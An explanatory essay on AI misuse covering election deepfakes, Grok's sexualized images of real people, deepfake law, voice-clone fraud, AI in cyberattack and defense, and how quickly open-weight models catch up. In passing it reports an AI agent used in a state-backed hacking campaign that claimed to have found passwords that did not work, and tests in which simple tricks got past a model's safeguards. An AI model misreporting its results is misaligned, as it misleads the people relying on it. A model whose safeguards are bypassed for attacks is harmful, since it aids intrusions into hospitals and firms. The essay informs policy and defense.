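Photographers were faking pictures within a few decades of the camera's invention. In the 1860s William Mumler of Boston sold portraits in which a customer's dead relative seemed to hover behind the chair. By 1912 retouching worried enough people that Congress considered making it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The bill died in the Senate. In 1950 opponents of Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland gave voters a composite of two photographs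 that seemed to show him listening closely to a Communist leader. Tydings lost, though it is hard to say how much the picture mattered. Adobe released Photoshop in 1990, and soon anyone with a home computer could do similar work.

Newspapers and courts still rely on photographs because they check who took a picture and how it reached them. The comparison with photo editing therefore assumes that forged pictures do harm by deceiving people, and that people can protect themselves by checking where a picture came from. These assumptions fit political deception well, fraud partly, and sexual images hardly at all.

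### Fake pictures in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many officials and journalists expected deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) to mislead voters on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that actors, impersonators or Photoshop experts could have produced a similar deception without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

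Other counts from 2024 are similar. The News Literacy Project collected more than 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US presidential election, and only 6% used AI, according to Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren’t Very Good*. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found just 27 AI-made items that went viral in that year's European elections, mostly among people who already agreed with them. Simpler tricks, such as slowing down a recording to make a politician seem to slur her words, were much more common.

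The best-known forgery of the year was a phone call to New Hampshire voters in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million federal fine, but a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

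These counts include only forgeries that somebody noticed, and the tools available in 2024 were worse than today's. For later elections, individual cases are easier to find than careful counts. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a forged news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it, Meta removed it, and she won easily. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI accounted for only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

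Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people accept falsehoods that suit their existing beliefs, so a more realistic forgery adds little. For instance, the false story that immigrants were eating pets spread widely in 2024 without depending on AI. If they are right, better tools won't change national elections much. Their argument is weaker for a town council race, where few reporters are watching and the few hundred dollars AI saves could matter to a forger.

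Deepfakes also let politicians dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. Checking the source worked in that case because thousands of people attended and many took their own pictures. It would work less well for a secret recording with one witness.

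### From hours of work to one typed sentence

Before AI, making a fake nude picture of a particular woman meant finding a body that matched her face in pose and lighting, then blending the two by hand. A convincing result could take a skilled person hours. In 2017 Reddit users began using AI to put celebrities' faces into pornography, but the early tools still required a lot of technical skill, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). "Nudify" apps removed the need for that skill, since a user only has to upload an ordinary photograph to get a fake nude within minutes.

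Grok shortened the process further. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that an abuser once had to get a tool, upload a picture of the victim, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere. On X, he could reply to a photograph a woman had posted with a one-line request, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation.

Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Elon Musk drew attention to the feature on December 31, 2025, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of 20,000 and estimated a total of more than 23,000. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual forgeries, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

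On January 8, X limited image requests to paying users. A week later it said it would block requests to show real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's separate app and website still allowed such images in private. Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report on LexisNexis, and the European Commission opened an investigation.

The restrictions greatly reduced the abuse on X but did not end it. Fontana and colleagues collected about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, about 3% of the total, a user had asked for and received a sexualized picture of a real person. The New York Times had judged 41% of Grok's images in early January to be sexualized pictures of women, but it used a broader definition, so the true decline was probably smaller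 than the drop from 41% to 3%.

About 81% of the people in the pictures appeared to be women. The researchers classed nearly a quarter as private individuals, though their method often misjudged who was a public figure. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so X could have prevented many of them by closing a few accounts.

The total number of victims is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Surveys can greatly overstate rare events, as they probably did with defensive gun uses, but this one also missed victims who never learned that the images existed.

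Forgery has become easier, and this has changed who the victims are. In the early years, forgers mostly chose celebrities, whose pictures were easy to find and whose fans would look at the results. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that forgers increasingly target people they know at school or work. A boy who would never have learned Photoshop to humiliate a classmate can now do it on impulse.

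Checking where a picture came from doesn't help a woman shown in a sexual forgery. Everyone who saw Grok post such pictures knew they were fake, and the women in them were still humiliated. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and limit their reassuring argument to political misinformation. They count sexual forgeries among AI's real dangers.

### The laws on sexual forgeries

Congress passed the Take It Down Act before the Grok affair, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real images and AI forgeries. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know about.

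The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. The FTC (2026) sent reminders to fifteen large companies, including X, and opened a website for complaints. It also warned twelve nudify sites to comply or risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC told the sites that the letter was not a formal finding against them. Victims have to do much of the work themselves, and the FTC asks them to report any platform that has not acted after 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

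The Justice Department handles criminal enforcement. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports that it seized several sites that published forged nudes in June 2026. In September, a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Strahler had also stalked his victims and made sexual images of children, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a single forged picture of an adult.

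The early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. Within a week of the bill's passage in the House of Representatives, MrDeepfakes closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for the effect on three other sites, using activity in each site's other pornography sections to estimate the activity otherwise expected in its section for sexual forgeries. Activity in the forgery sections did not fall below that estimate on any site, and posts and requests increased. This suggests that users mostly moved to other sites. But the data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to start removing images within 48 hours, so they don't measure the effect of that rule.

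*It Takes a Forum* (2026) also finds that forum users know the Act covers platforms and people who share the images, but not people who request them, advertise tools or teach others how to use them. Britain went further in early 2026, when a law took effect that bans creating such an image even if nobody shares it.

Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and Grok's developer, xAI, sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, thinks people should shun the apps and those who use them, but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly violates the First Amendment. In another Techdirt article that month, Masnick reported that xAI had sued one of its own users, and that police had arrested others over child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. X could report these people because they used its service, but someone who makes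 the same picture at home with an open-weight model leaves no record for a company to report.

### Cloned voices and faces

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Criminals could not have done this with photo editing, because an edited still image can't pass for a person on a video call.

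The 2025 annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) was the first to include a section on AI. Of the more than one million complaints IC3 received, 22,364 mentioned AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The table combines loss figures from IC3, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

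| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email fraud | $3 billion | over $30 million | 1% |

Calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble accounted for only about $5 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews, though they get a lot of attention. Older adults suffered $352 million of the losses, AARP reports.

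AI's true share of losses is uncertain. The FBI warns that its figures may be too low because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Someone fooled by a very good clone would probably report an ordinary fraud. But the AI figures include fake profiles and documents as well as voices and faces, and some of these scams would have worked without AI. The share of losses that involve AI could be several times 4%, but the share caused by AI could be smaller.

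Checking the source is a good defense against a cloned voice. An employee can call the finance director back on a known number, and a company can require two people to approve a large transfer. These checks work however realistic the clone is. But a frightened grandparent may not think to call back, and most people have had far less practice doubting a familiar voice than doubting a photograph.

### Why copiers block banknotes

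Governments and manufacturers once cooperated to build protection against forgery into the tools themselves. In the 1990s, cheap scanners and color printers let amateurs copy banknotes. American officials reported that digital copies grew from under 1% of the counterfeits they found in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* reported that the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, formed a working party that sought help from hardware and software companies. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group carries on this work and now has 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members, according to its *About CBCDG*.

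Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles, and color copiers that detect it will not make a usable copy. Central banks also gave photo-editing software companies free code for detecting banknotes. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that Adobe added the code to Photoshop in October 2003, after which the program would not open pictures of banknotes. The Federal Reserve would not say how many other companies used the code.

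A determined counterfeiter could get around the block with an older version of Photoshop or a free program that lacked the code. The block's effect is also hard to separate from that of better-designed notes and careful cashiers. Still, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* describes the overall economic losses from counterfeiting as generally limited, though nobody reimburses a shopkeeper who accepts a fake. A single false note does little damage, so a block that discourages most amateurs is useful even if professionals get past it.

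The central banks had unusual advantages. They design banknotes, so they can print the same mark on every genuine one. A few companies made most of the copiers and photo software. Every central bank wanted the same protection. Hardly any honest customer needed a realistic copy of a banknote, so false alarms did little harm.

Sexual forgeries offer none of these advantages. A woman's face has no mark for software to detect. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of versions of open models that people have tuned to make such images, so no small group of companies could block them all. Many edits also look harmless when described in words. Fontana and colleagues found some requests for a shorter hem or a more transparent fabric, which a fashion designer might also ask for.

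The difference between an abusive picture and an acceptable one is often consent, which software can't detect. Human reviewers couldn't establish it either. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and the researchers had no way to check. Software that blocks 3D printers from making gun parts also has trouble telling them from harmless shapes, but it doesn't need to know whether anyone has agreed to the print.

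### Detectors, labels and removal

Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that software for detecting AI forgeries did about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on standard test collections. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI videos that viewers recognized from 10.7% to 21.6%, but viewers still missed most of them. An AI company can hide a watermark in its model's output, but a skilled forger can remove it or use an open-weight model that doesn't add one.

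Provenance labels instead help honest people prove that a picture is real. A camera can attach a digital signature to each photograph it takes, and editing software can add a signed record of later changes. Adobe and other companies have promoted a common standard for these records since 2021. A newspaper could use these records to defend a genuine picture against a politician who calls it fake. But most genuine pictures still have no signature, and websites often remove signatures from uploaded files, so a missing signature is little evidence of forgery. A label also doesn't help the victim of a sexual forgery, because viewers already know the picture is fake.

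Removal suits sexual forgeries better because it works whether or not anyone believes the picture. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests a legal duty can prompt platforms to remove images. Researchers reported sexual images to X, which quickly removed those reported as copyright violations but had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual after three weeks. American copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act on a complaint, and the Take It Down Act now gives them a similar reason to act on intimate images. Once a platform has removed a picture, it can also store a digital fingerprint and block exact copies automatically, much as a copier blocks a known banknote. This method can't block a new forgery because the platform has no fingerprint to match it against.

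A fast removal rule also encourages platforms to delete pictures before checking the complaints. As Cole notes, free-speech advocates fear that people will use false complaints to censor lawful pictures. But for many victims, 48 hours is too long. At its January rate, Grok would have posted nearly a million images in that time, and a victim's classmates could have seen and saved her picture within minutes. X's own restrictions stopped many images before anyone saw them, which no removal rule can do. But they worked only because Grok ran on the company's computers.

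## Does AI help attackers or defenders of computer systems more?

Defenders of software can act earlier than people who remove forged pictures, because a programmer can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it. Attackers and defenders therefore compete to find flaws first, and for more than thirty years they have used many of the same free tools.

### Tools that anyone could download

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned the computers on a network for known weaknesses. One newspaper compared this to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. The feared wave of break-ins did not come, and later scanners such as Nmap and Nessus became standard tools for network defenders. But a scanner helps only those who run it and act on the results. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers,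 and found serious weaknesses in more than 60%.

Fuzzing can find unknown flaws in a program by feeding it large amounts of random input until something breaks. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin reported in 1990 that this crashed or froze at least a quarter of the standard Unix programs they tested. When they repeated the tests five years later, many of the same flaws were still there. Fuzzing became a major defensive tool once large companies paid for it. Since 2016, Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software, which by 2025 had helped projects find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws.

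Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that automated bug-finding tools such as fuzzers gave defenders an advantage, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A developer has the source code and can add checks that expose hidden errors, while an attacker often has only the finished program. Developers can also test before release, when a flaw endangers nobody, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, so they ask whether AI calls for stronger government action than fuzzers did.

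One reason AI might help attackers more than fuzzers did is that turning a crash found by a fuzzer into a break-in usually took an expert. AI models can do much of that work. They can also find flaws that fuzzers miss. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software that had survived millions of hours of fuzzing. But a model can also write the fix, which a fuzzer can't.

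### Worms that arrived after the fix

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The table lists four that exploited flaws in Microsoft software. Microsoft had published a fix before each outbreak.

| Worm | Days from fix to outbreak | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 31 | $2.6 billion |
| Slammer, 2003 | 185 | about $1 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 | up to $4 billion |
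| NotPetya, 2017 | 105 | $10 billion |

The damage figures are rough, but the dates are undisputed. Slammer reached about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, so administrators who had not already installed the fix had no time to do so. NotPetya could also spread to computers that had the fix, using passwords it collected from other computers on the same network.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Hospitals have reasons to delay updates. They can't easily switch off a machine that patients need, some equipment works only with old versions of Windows, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights. Schools and small firms often have nobody whose job is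 to install updates.

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Google's security researchers found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon reported in 2024 that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Both findings date from before AI agents could do much hacking.

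Damaging worms became less common after 2004, when Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default and pushed automatic updates. Kapoor and Narayanan also credit better browsers, automated testing and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). None of these measures restricted who could own a computer. They took years, though, and worked least well for organizations that could not update automatically.

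### What attackers have done with AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had directed an AI agent at about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, but that only a few of the attacks succeeded and the agent sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check the account.

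In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware that, while running on a victim's computer, requested commands from an open-weight AI model. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group.

In February 2026, Amazon reported the clearest example of AI helping unskilled attackers. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. They looked for weak passwords and control panels that anyone could reach over the internet, and exploited no software flaws. When a target was well defended, they moved on to another.

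These cases show that AI lets a few people attack many targets at once. They are poor evidence of how much damage AI has added, because attacks on some of the victims might have succeeded without it. Company reports also probably miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of fixes

Defenders have used AI on a much larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*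 (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join.

By October the company had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The count of more than 33,000 serious flaws relies on a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it.

The results for open-source software are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes them on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserved some of the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2.

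| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, and some may not describe real flaws. Even so, people now find flaws much faster than they fix them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that AI models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

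Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is the project's most persistent critic. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), Garrity counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that a project has released, whether or not the project replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, though both are small compared with 37,966.

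Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws he credits to Anthropic, and infers that the danger has been exaggerated. This is hard to judge, because attackers use only a few percent of all published flaws, and these statistics don't distinguish flaws that developers fixed in time from flaws that never mattered. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right about the other models, attackers may already be able to find many of the same flaws.

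The reports overload the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours checking five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos and found one real flaw, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and judged six to be minor, while nine were still pending. Curl is unusually well tested, so a scanner will probably do better elsewhere. But the models also overstate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

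Companies that repair their own code do much better. In its May report, Anthropic said that business customers had used one of its public models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Careful checking seems to help too. Cornelißen runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source projects and verifies every result before reporting it. The projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws he reported.

Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

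### Arguments for each side

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that there is no single answer. Events since then are much more relevant to some of the arguments than to others.

Perhaps the best argument for defense is that defenders decide which machines to connect, who may log in and what software to run. Lohn thinks that if expert AI became widely available, every organization could protect itself as well as the best-defended companies do now. Amazon's case shows how much the basics matter, since better passwords would have protected many of the victims. It also shows the argument's limit, because any chatbot could have told the owners to change their passwords, so they probably lacked attention more than expertise.

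Defenders can also set up several barriers, and an attacker who trips an alarm at any of them may lose all their progress. But attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. If a company stops 99% of attempts, attackers have about a 10% chance of getting in with ten attempts and a 63% chance with a hundred. If AI multiplies attempts by ten, the company must stop about 99.9% of them to stay as safe as before. The Chinese campaign and Amazon's case both suggest that AI does multiply attempts. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice and trace the attackers.

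Defenders can run large AI models on their own computers, while an attacker inside someone else's network has to use a small model or send data out and risk detection. This gives defenders an advantage when the attack takes place on their machines, but not when an attacker downloads open-source code and searches it for flaws at home.

In Lohn's example, a defender's AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses and an attacker's AI finds only a thousand, but the attacker still gets in if even one of the thousand is not among the million. This depends on the two sides finding different flaws, and different searchers do find some of the same ones. Garrity identified 18 flaws that someone had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. He also cites more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign of overlap, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate there as a repeat of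 one of the company's own findings. How much attackers' and defenders' findings overlap remains unknown.

Attackers also benefit because many products share the same code. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let someone impersonate a bank's website. The project fixed it, but each manufacturer must then add the new version to its own products. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects AI-assisted searches of shared code to uncover many more flaws that several suppliers must fix together. She compares a recent case to a 2008 flaw in the internet's address system, which dozens of companies had to repair in secret at the same time.

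AI may also add flaws to software. Lohn warns that faster programming will leave defenders with more code to protect, and The Hacker News cites a finding that about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the hopeful result that defenders eventually find every flaw, but they assumed that nobody was adding new ones.

Two of Lohn's arguments for defense are that attacks are illegitimate and can provoke retaliation. Recent events provide little evidence about either argument, but illegitimacy and the risk of retaliation probably restrain governments more than criminals.

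### Who gets the tools first

Early access is meant to let defenders use a new model before attackers have anything similar. Glasswing did this for the developers of important software. Anthropic has since extended this access to security professionals whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work because it can help attackers as well as defenders.

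The Hacker News reports that the company tested its safeguards on 50 simulated hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first request for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5. They blocked 46 tasks for people approved only for defensive work, and none for people approved to carry out authorized test attacks. With no safeguards blocking it, the model completed 34 of the tasks.

Access limits hurt honest people who lack approval, such as a volunteer programmer or the only technician at a small clinic. Anthropic says it is trying to block ordinary secure programming less often. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also promises $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. But credits pay for computing, and many projects are short of people. The advantage of early access is also temporary, because open-weight models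 eventually catch up.

### The wait for installation

An invented example shows how much a head start helps a hospital that installs updates slowly. A developer releases a program with one flaw on day 0. Without AI, the developer takes 100 days to find the flaw and 20 to write a fix, and the hospital installs the fix 60 days after that. Attackers need 80 days to find the flaw themselves and prepare an attack, or 10 days to work out an attack from the published fix. AI halves all these times except the hospital's 60 days. The hospital is exposed from the day attackers are ready until it installs the fix.

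| Who has AI | Attackers ready | Fix published | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 80 | Day 120 | Day 180 | 100 |
| Both sides | Day 40 | Day 60 | Day 120 | 80 |
| Attackers only | Day 40 | Day 120 | Day 180 | 140 |
| Developer only | Day 70 | Day 60 | Day 120 | 50 |

When both sides have AI, they find the flaw in half the time, but the hospital's exposure falls by only a fifth. If AI made everything except installation instant, the hospital would still be exposed for 60 days. Early access (the last row) cuts the exposure to 50 days, and attackers then learn about the flaw from the fix itself.

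The hospital could still be worse off, because AI also increases the number of known flaws. If one such flaw appears each year, the hospital is exposed for 80 days of that year. If ten appear at regular intervals, it is always exposed to at least two. Installing fixes faster would help far more than a better model would. Installing them within a week would cut the hospital's exposure to each flaw from 80 days to 27.

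AI seems to help defenders most when one company writes the software, fixes it and updates it automatically, as Mozilla does with Firefox. It helps attackers most against organizations that run old systems and update them late. Some hospital equipment will never be updated quickly, no matter who finds its flaws. Its owners can keep it off the internet, separate it from the rest of the network and store backups where an intruder can't reach them. These precautions also protect against undiscovered flaws, but somebody has to pay for them and set them up.

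## How long can access to a dangerous AI capability be held back?

A hospital that needs a year to replace or isolate its old equipment benefits from every month that attackers lack the best hacking models. The length of that delay depends on how fast other developers can match the leading companies and whether they publish their models.

### One cost rises while the other falls

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two things a government might try to control. One is the frontier, where developers spend more and more. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through an attack on the power grid. Its cost falls quickly once somebody has achieved it.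 Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match that model for a tenth of the price. Toner points out that the most feared kinds of misuse depend on fixed capabilities, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack.

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, a short formula gives the time it takes to reach any lower cost:

Years = log(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

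If we assume that the cost of a capability falls sixfold each year, one that costs $100 million will cost $1 million after about 2.6 years. Mosaic's price implies a slower fall, roughly threefold each year, and the image classifier whose cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years implies nearly fourfold.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
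|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Fourfold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 |

A rich criminal gang can afford $1 million, and Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend more than that on its weapons. Many individuals could raise $10,000. These sums cover only computing, but training a large model also takes skilled engineers.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, because the developer has already paid for the training. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with a weaker open-weight model from DeepSeek. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found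 that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000 of computing.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so most of its users have to rent machines. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a gaming computer catch up with frontier models within a year.

### How many months behind?

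Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026) did this with a general index of ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that a public Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

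The research group Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, averaged over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average lag was four months when an open-weight model counted as matching an older closed model unless the closed one was clearly better. It rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher.

Other estimates concern hacking, which matters more for misuse. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same kind of comparison for GLM-5.3.

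| Estimate, all from 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, December | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American one, December | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 to 6 months |
| CAISI, July | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. The longer end of its 2026 range comes from a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weak evidence of how either model would do against a company watching for intruders.

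Some of these figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers tune open-weight models more heavily for well-known tests. Leading companies also have unreleased models, which outsiders can't include in the comparison.

### The adaptation buffer

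Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. If the first warning comes when a company releases a closed model with the capability, the buffer is the lag between closed and open-weight models, roughly three to seven months on the estimates in the table. An earlier warning lengthens the buffer. If experts see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and an open-weight model follows five months after the first closed one, defenders have eleven months to prepare.

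There are two ways to lengthen the buffer, and Toner supports both. Developers can wait before publishing the weights of a model that sets a new standard. Developers and governments can also improve their forecasts, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps novices. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had announced that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

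In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic and were judging a competitor, though CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Barry's estimate leaves some doubt that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. If it does, defenders had a head start of four or five months.

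That was long enough for Mozilla to repair Firefox, but in November open-source projects still had not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Defenses take even longer in biology. The White House's new rules on DNA orders take full effect eleven months after it issued them, longer than any lag in the table.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs do not let everyone catch up with the leading developers, because the leaders benefit too. Pilz and colleagues express this in a simple model:

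Performance = f(g(money spent on training))

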